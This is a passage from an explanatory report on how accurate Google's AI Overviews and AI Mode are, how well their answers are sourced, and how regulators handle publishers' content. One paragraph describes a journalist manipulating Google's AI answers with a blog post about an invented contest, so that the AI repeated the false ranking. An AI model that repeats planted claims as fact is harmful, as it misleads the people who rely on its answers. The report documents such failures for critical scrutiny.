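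This advantage comes mostly from links far down the page. Half of the ordinary links led to sites where anyone can post, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Xu and colleagues also counted only the top three ordinary links, which scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources (0.753 against 0.736). People mostly read the first few results, so this comparison is more useful.

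*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another comparison, covered 14,212 queries. It found that Google's AI answers gave less visibility than ordinary results to popular and institutional websites, and more to services Google owns. The AI answers also changed more than ordinary results when the researchers repeated a search or edited it slightly.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how faithfully the answers reflected them, so better sources would not necessarily make the answers more faithful. When The New York Times asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organization's website, which lists Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his joining.

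### Questions with one right answer

At the newspaper's request, the AI company Oumi measured the overviews' accuracy directly, using 4,326 questions with known answers from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions. One AI model compared each overview's answer with the known one, and another checked the overview's statements against its citations.

The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the hardest questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, with Gemini 3. Correct overviews became harder to confirm over the same period, as the share whose citations did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. With Gemini 3, only 39% of all overviews were both right and fully supported.

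One unsupported detail makes an overview fail the stricter test, even if it answers the question correctly. The citations supported 67% of individual claims, still well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since Oumi compared each claim with the passage that Google's link pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure than most trending searches.

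### From a percentage to a number of mistakes

The New York Times reported that a 9% error rate means tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this figure assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. The table shows the calculation repeated with two measured rates.

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour |
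|---|---|---|
| All searches | 571 million | 51 million |
| 42%, as in Agarwal and Sen's trial | 240 million | 22 million |
| 13.7%, as in Xu and colleagues' sample | 78 million | 7 million |

Both measured rates come from the US, while the five trillion searches are worldwide. The calculation also assumes that Google's error rate on everyday questions is the same as on SimpleQA's, which is doubtful. If it were only a third as high, the figure in the middle row would be about 7 million. The result is very large under any of these assumptions, but it could easily be a seventh of the headline figure.

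### Answers about babies and pregnancy

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, most of them real Bing searches, on Google in April 2025, before Gemini 3. Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of them.

On 322 results pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, an extract from a single web page displayed as a direct answer. People who compared the two found them inconsistent in about a third of cases. Most of these differed on a number, such as how long a baby's acne lasts. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright, but one of those concerned whether feta cheese is safe to eat during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

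The study did not measure how often the overviews were wrong. When an overview and a snippet disagree, at least one usually has a problem, but it could be the snippet. Hu and colleagues also found that 11% of overviews advised readers to consult a health professional. That figure is hard to judge because there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, and many everyday questions about babies don't need it.

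Google appears to catch some bad answers. In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews were also inconsistent with the featured snippet much more often.

### Answers checked against doctors' criteria

A newer study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), tested AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3.5. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection in which doctors have listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. An AI model graded the overviews against these lists.

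The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were false. For 2,065 of the overviews, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of these overviews made at least one such claim. Of the overviews about emergencies, 95% told people to seek care with appropriate urgency.

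Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements they could check (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Xu and colleagues found 95% support for health claims, but in only 74 health overviews, all for trending searches. The HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words and often describe a complicated situation. The two teams also used different software to check the claims.

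Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those without any citations were about as accurate as the rest. This may be because Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and the links are added afterwards. Google also says that the links are chosen after the answer is written. But Agnoli and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as outdated sources. Their software also disagreed with human reviewers on 19 of 100 statements, and such errors could hide a real relationship between support and accuracy.

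### Tests of AI Mode itself

*Google Search: AI Overview & AI Mode* (2026), by Common Sense Media, is the most useful comparison of the two products. The organization, which reviews technology for families, tested both between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode on the first day of testing.

| Test | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
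|---|---|---|
| Right answers to questions with a known answer | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| Fully accurate about news from the previous few days | About 75% | About 75% |
| Rejected a false assumption in the question | About 50% | About 80% |
| Gave a helpline or medical referral when a child needed one | 58% | 77% |

The researchers tested how the products handled false assumptions by asking about events that had not happened. When they asked for the final outcome of a US government case against TikTok that was still in court, both products described the case as finished, and the AI Overview's answer included a $400 million settlement.

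AI Mode's memory of the conversation sometimes helped. After searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on their knuckles. The AI Overview suggested eczema, but AI Mode identified it as a possible sign of an eating disorder. AI Mode scored lower than AI Overviews on a test of social bias, where the right response was that the question did not give enough information to answer. Both products usually answered with a stereotype instead.

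The first three rows of the table come from only 280 prompts, divided between the two products and several accounts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap on false assumptions is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Earlier evidence also favored AI Mode. In August 2025 The Washington Post and a group of librarians asked nine AI tools difficult questions, and AI Mode gave the most accurate answers, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?* The librarians preferred it to AI Overviews. However, Google has changed the model several times since then.

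Thirteen testers from the English health service's libraries tried both products for NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*. They found that the answers were usually accurate but incomplete. They also found that repeating a question could produce a different answer and different sources. Common Sense Media found that 43% of repeated history questions got answers that differed in important ways.

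Nobody appears to have checked AI Mode's citations claim by claim on the scale of the AI Overviews studies. Common Sense Media examined more than 2,100 citations from the two products together and found that 29% led to forums, social media and other sites where anyone can post. That figure doesn't show whether the sources supported the answers. None of these tests covers Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Mode's default model since November 2026.

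### Google's objections

Google told The New York Times that Oumi's test had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The errors probably matter little. Oumi points out that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on SimpleQA and Google's own corrected version of it. The second criticism is stronger. People rarely ask Google trivia designed to be difficult, so the 9% error rate should not be applied to all searches. HealthBench has a similar weakness because its questions were written for chatbots, but Agnoli and colleagues got much the same results using only the shorter ones.

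But the objection doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues, who took their queries from Google's list of trending searches. Even under their most generous assumption, at least 5% of claims were unsupported.

Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, manipulated Google's AI answers with a blog post about an invented hot dog eating championship for technology journalists, in which he put himself in first place. A day later, Google's AI answer listed him as the best. Google gave a similar reply here, calling most such examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." Google is right that few people will ever search for this, but the trick worked because no other page covered the subject, and the same could be true of a new supplement or a small investment company.

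Google also told Common Sense Media that it had changed how its products respond to some of the prompts in the report, but Common Sense Media did not check this before publication. Fixing individual prompts helps anyone who asks the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the error rate has fallen. Measuring that would require new questions of the same kind. Oumi's two rounds show why tests are worth repeating after an upgrade, since accuracy improved while the citations got worse.

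More basically, many of these studies don't show how often ordinary search results would have misled people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison and found that AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than ordinary links at keeping readers away from false information. The summaries still rejected the falsehoods most of the time. Chatbots that could search the web did better than either.

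### Whether readers catch the mistakes

In small print under an AI Overview, Google tells people to double-check the response. At the 1% click rate in the Pew data, about ten of every 1,000 people who read an overview with one unsupported claim would open any of its sources. An overview cites eight pages on average, so some of those ten would open the wrong one. A reader would have to open every cited page to be sure that none supports the claim.

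People who doubt an answer are probably more likely to check it. In the interview study *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, most participants who read the overviews were skeptical of them, and nobody reported ending their search there. But people may be more careful when a researcher is watching.

Readers can also notice a mistake without clicking. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the answer in the AI Overview was that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below it. AI Mode doesn't list ordinary results under its answer, so its users are less likely to come across such a contradiction.

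Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong. One of the NHS testers noticed that an AI Mode answer had left out useful advice on safe staffing levels for nurses, but only after reading the guidance that the answer cited.

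## What control website owners and regulators have

AI answers depend on pages that other people own, and some of those people object. Take the cycling magazine with its guide to replacing an inner tube. Its owner might want any of four things:

- to leave Google Search altogether
- to stay in the ordinary results but keep the guide out of AI answers
- to appear in AI answers but stop Google from training its models on the guide
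- to let Google use the guide in return for payment

Google has settings for the first two. Its setting for training also blocks some other uses, so it does not quite provide the third. An owner who wants payment has to negotiate with Google, because there is no setting for requesting it.

### The settings and their side effects

| Setting | What it stops | Effect in ordinary Search |
|---|---|---|
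| Blocking Google's crawler in robots.txt | Google reading the page | The page loses nearly all its visitors from Google |
| A "nosnippet" tag on the page | Extracts from the page, including in AI answers | The link stays but has no text under it |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and use in Google's AI products outside Search | None |
| The "Search generative AI" setting | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | None, according to Google |

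Robots.txt is a text file that specifies which pages on a website crawlers should skip. If a website owner uses it to block Google's crawler, the site disappears from AI answers but also from ordinary search results, except perhaps for a bare link.

Until 2026, the main way for a website to stay in Google Search but out of its AI answers was to forbid snippets, the extracts shown with search links. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that its snippet controls also apply to AI Overviews. AI Mode links only to pages that can appear with a snippet, so forbidding snippets removes a page's links there too. But the page's ordinary search link then has no description, which gives people less reason to choose it over the links around it.

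Website owners can add a Google-Extended line to robots.txt to limit what Google may do with its copies of their pages. PPC Land explains that Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, so Google's usual crawler still copies the pages. The line has no effect on AI Mode's use of those pages to write answers.

Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in products such as the Gemini app, so a website owner can't refuse one and allow the other. Publishers asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to require separate settings. Google objected that publishers could then "free-ride" by accepting the visitors that grounding brings while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA did not require separate settings.

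The newest setting is the only one designed to remove a site from Search's AI answers and nothing else. Google began testing it in Search Console on 3 June 2026, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. PPC Land reports that Google includes every site unless the owner changes the setting. A site that opts out gets no links or visitors from the AI features, but Google says it will not use the choice to rank the site elsewhere in Search. The test started with some UK owners. The marketing agency Herdl says US owners have since reported seeing the setting, and Google plans to offer it worldwide.

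The choice applies to a whole Search Console property, which is usually a whole website. The magazine therefore can't use it to withhold its repair guides while leaving its race calendar in AI Mode. Google has until March 2027 to offer page-by-page control in the UK.

None of these settings stops AI Mode from getting the same information elsewhere. It can still explain how to replace an inner tube by using another website, even one that summarizes the magazine's guide. The UK rules also let Google obtain withheld pages from open-source datasets, though it may not pay another company to crawl the site on its behalf.

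### What an owner gives up by refusing

When one website opts out, the AI answer usually still appears. Suppose 1,000 people search for how to replace an inner tube and see an AI Overview. The first two rows of this table use invented numbers, and the last applies Agarwal and Sen's finding that people made 61% more clicks without the overview.

| Situation | Clicks on the magazine's ordinary link | Clicks on its link in the overview | Total |
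|---|---|---|---|
| The magazine stays in | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Only the magazine opts out | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Every website opts out and Google shows no overview | 177 | 0 | 177 |

Some of the ten readers might use the ordinary link instead, so the magazine could lose fewer than ten visits. But it can't reach 177 visits on its own. Each website may do best by staying in while its rivals do, even if they would all do better by leaving together.

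Website owners are unlikely to withdraw together because many want to be in AI answers. A bike shop, for example, would be glad if AI Mode recommended its inner tubes. Competing publishers might also break competition law by agreeing to withdraw together.

Opting out could lose a site more visitors in AI Mode than in AI Overviews. A site that opts out of AI Overviews still has its ordinary link further down the page, but AI Mode shows no ordinary results under its answer. People using AI Mode would not reach the site unless they went back to ordinary Search. Google's promise about ranking therefore matters less as more searches move to AI Mode.

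An owner also can't opt out of AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews. Several publishers asked for separate settings, and some warned that they might have to accept AI Mode because they needed to appear in AI Overviews. Google replied that the two features increasingly work as one. The Competition and Markets Authority thought separate settings could be effective but might make the choice too complicated, and it did not require them.

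News sites have another reason to hesitate before opting out. Search Engine Journal reports that the tracking company NewzDash found Google showing Top Stories, its row of news articles, inside some AI Overviews in the US. A site that opts out could also lose its place in those rows.

### The publishers' argument and Google's replies

Publishers say that Google has changed the terms on which they let it copy their pages. "Google has broken the bargain that underpins the internet," said Tim Cowen, a lawyer who advises groups of publishers and advertisers, as DW reported. Their case for regulation has four steps:

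1. Publishers cannot do without Google.
2. If they refuse to supply its AI answers, they lose search traffic.
3. Their consent is therefore not free.
4. Regulators should therefore set the terms, including payment.

Google's dominance of search is good evidence that publishers need it. PPC Land reports that the European Commission reached a similar view in a July 2026 decision, noting that nearly all websites admit Google's crawler because disappearing from its index is not an option. Google stresses that it has competitors in AI, and told the Competition and Markets Authority that some of the proposed rules could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". Those companies compete with Google for people who want written answers, but they are a poor alternative for publishers, who get far fewer visitors from chatbots than from Google.

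Before June 2026, website owners could keep their pages out of AI answers only by giving up their snippets or leaving Search, so the claim that refusing reduces search traffic was stronger then. Google can now reply that owners who refuse keep their ordinary ranking. It can also fairly say that a site that withdraws from AI answers should not expect visitors from them. However, an AI Overview draws readers away from the ordinary links below it whether or not the owners of those pages let it use their content, and the new setting gives them no way to avoid that loss.

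Whether website owners consent freely depends partly on the default. A plumber who has never opened Search Console has automatically let Google use their home page in AI Mode. Some publishers told the UK regulator that Google should have to ask first, because they had agreed to crawling only so that Google could display and link to their pages.

Google denies that it coerces anyone, and it told the regulator that Search is "an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features". On this view, a publisher who wants the ordinary links but not the AI answers is asking for part of a product that Google offers as a whole. The argument has some merit, since Google has long added features to the results page without asking each site owner. But the new setting weakens it, because Google has shown that it can leave a site out of the AI answers and keep it in the rest of Search.

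Even if publishers don't consent freely, requiring Google to pay them needs a further argument. If the problem is that publishers can't refuse safely, regulators could make refusal safer and leave the price to negotiation, which is roughly what the UK has done. Google resists imposed terms more generally. In a US lawsuit by the magazine publisher Penske Media, it defends its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms Penske wants, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. US law usually lets even a very large company choose whom it does business with and on what terms.

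Leaving the price to negotiation favors Google, which can replace almost any single website. Without the magazine's guide, AI Mode could use one of many others, so Google has little reason to pay for it, even though it could not write the answer without any guides. A large newspaper with exclusive reporting is in a better position. Two respondents to the UK consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued for compulsory licensing because of this imbalance. They said Google's bargaining power had undermined a European Union copyright law that let publishers refuse the use of their work or demand a fee.

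### The legal position in December 2026

| Proceeding | Decided | Still open | Is AI Mode named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK publisher requirement | Google must offer an opt-out, data and clear attribution | Whether Google must pay | Yes |
| EU inquiry into publishers' content | Nothing | Whether Google broke competition law | Yes |
| EU search-data measures | Google must share data from January 2027 | How much they cover AI Mode | Not in the Commission's announcement |
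| US search monopoly case | Google broke the law, and a judge has set remedies | Appeals by both sides | The remedies include no publisher opt-out for it |
| Penske Media's lawsuit | Nothing | Whether the case can proceed | The dispute centers on AI Overviews |

### The UK's requirements

The Competition and Markets Authority can set rules for Google because it has designated the company as having "strategic market status" in general search. It imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June 2026. Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December, and Google must offer page-by-page control from March 2027.

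Google must let publishers withhold their pages from being used to ground or train its AI, including in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Google told the regulator that it could apply Google-Extended to fine-tuning models used only to write Search's AI answers. Publishers who want to refuse both grounding and training may therefore need two settings. Google does not have to remove pages it has already used in training, which it said it could not do.

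The requirement also bars Google from punishing a site for refusing, whether by lowering its rank in the UK or by retaliating in other countries. It applies to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An American cycling magazine, for example, can use it to stay out of answers shown in the UK, but not answers shown in the US.

Google must give website owners figures including impressions, clicks and click-through rates, according to a summary by the CMA (2026). It must also provide referral data, so owners can tell which visitors came from an AI feature and whether they stay, subscribe or buy something. Owners could then test Google's claim that clicks from AI answers are more valuable. But the figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, so owners won't be able to tell how many readers came from AI Mode alone.

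Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' material clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it. The regulator dropped a proposal to make Google publish measurements of how factual its answers are. It reasoned that figures from Google alone would not help people compare AI services and could put the company at a disadvantage. Google must still explain how it measures factuality.

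Many publishers wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to make Google use separate crawlers for ordinary Search and AI. Website owners could then block one and admit the other, as some already do with other AI companies' crawlers. The regulator thought this would work about as well as better settings but cost much more. Google's main crawler accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and a second one on that scale would add to the load on Google's computers and other people's websites. The regulator also pointed out that somebody would still have to check what Google did with the pages after copying them.

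The requirement sets no price for publishers' content. CMA officials expect the opt-out to give news organizations more bargaining power with Google, and plan to monitor how many publishers opt out and what deals they make. Low use could mean either that most owners are happy to appear in AI answers or that they see no point in opting out while their competitors stay.

Two more requirements followed later in June. One covers fair ranking for businesses, and the other lets people transfer their search data to authorized companies, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. A further requirement, on user choice, is still a proposal. The regulator opened its latest consultation on 23 September and published the responses on 26 October, according to CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026). None of these three requirements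 mainly concerns publishers' consent.

### The European Union's inquiry and data rules

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content (European Commission, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). Its stated concerns cover both AI Overviews and AI Mode (SCL, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, 2025). They also cover YouTube videos, which creators cannot upload without letting Google use them, while YouTube's rules stop rival companies from training AI on them.

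The Commission has not decided whether Google broke the law, and it has no legal deadline for doing so. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, asking whether they would use it and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's redesigned search box. The publishers' answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune.

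Five French publishers' trade groups have since added to the case with a complaint submitted in October. It includes evidence gathered after Google's French launch on 22 July, according to Rijo (2026), *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Burnod (2026) reports in *Google AI Overview* that the complaint covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

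In August, a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). The authority had not ordered payment.

The EU's rules on search data aim to help other search engines compete with Google. They are part of the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out the binding measures of 16 July 2026. From January 2027, Google must share anonymized data about what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Chatbots that can search the web also qualify for the data.

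Google had offered such data since 2024, but its privacy method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. PPC Land reports that only one company had bought a license, and that company had acquired only a small sample. Under the new rules, the price mainly reflects Google's cost of sharing the data. Each search engine can receive the data for up to five years and may use it to improve its search service, but not to train general-purpose AI models.

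Website owners could benefit if this produces a strong competitor that sends them visitors, because they would then lose less by refusing Google. That could take years, and the measures give owners no say over AI answers in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much the data will reveal about AI Mode. In April, the Knight Georgetown Institute (2026), a research center at Georgetown University, asked the Commission to state whether the data would include clicks on links in AI Mode. The rules cover queries that people enter in Google Search "on any access point", which could include AI Mode. But the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* notes that Google must remove unusually long queries to protect privacy. Since AI Mode queries tend to be long, many may never reach Google's competitors.

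A week later, on 23 July, the Commission also found that Google Search illegally favors Google's own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and hotels. That ruling, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), concerns how Google ranks these services against competitors', not how it uses articles in AI answers.

### The US monopoly case and publishers' lawsuits

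US courts have not given publishers a way to keep their pages out of Google's AI. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The government then asked for remedies that included such an opt-out, but Mehta refused it in September 2025. He also declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He restricted Google's exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

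Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, brought its own lawsuit against Google in September 2025. In a filing of 12 February 2026, it argued that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply content for AI without payment. According to PPC Land, one of Penske's main legal theories is reciprocal dealing, which here means that Google sends visitors only to publishers who supply content for its AI. Another is tying, where a company makes people accept one product to get another. Penske also accuses Google of using this conduct to maintain its monopoly.

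Google asked the court in January to dismiss the whole case. It argued that there was no coercion, tying or harm to competition, and that Penske was attacking lawful product improvements, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). Mehta, who is also the judge in this case, does not appear to have ruled on the request. If he rejects it, Penske will still have to prove its claims. Google's new opt-out could complicate those claims, although it came nine months after the lawsuit began and would not undo any earlier harm.

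In March 2026 Mehta dismissed a similar case brought by the owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, who had sued over Google's AI features and other practices. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that he found they lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim) and had not plausibly alleged that Google has monopoly power in online news. Penske's case relies more on Google's power in search, where Mehta has already found a monopoly. It could still fail if he decides that US competition law does not protect content suppliers like Penske from that monopoly.
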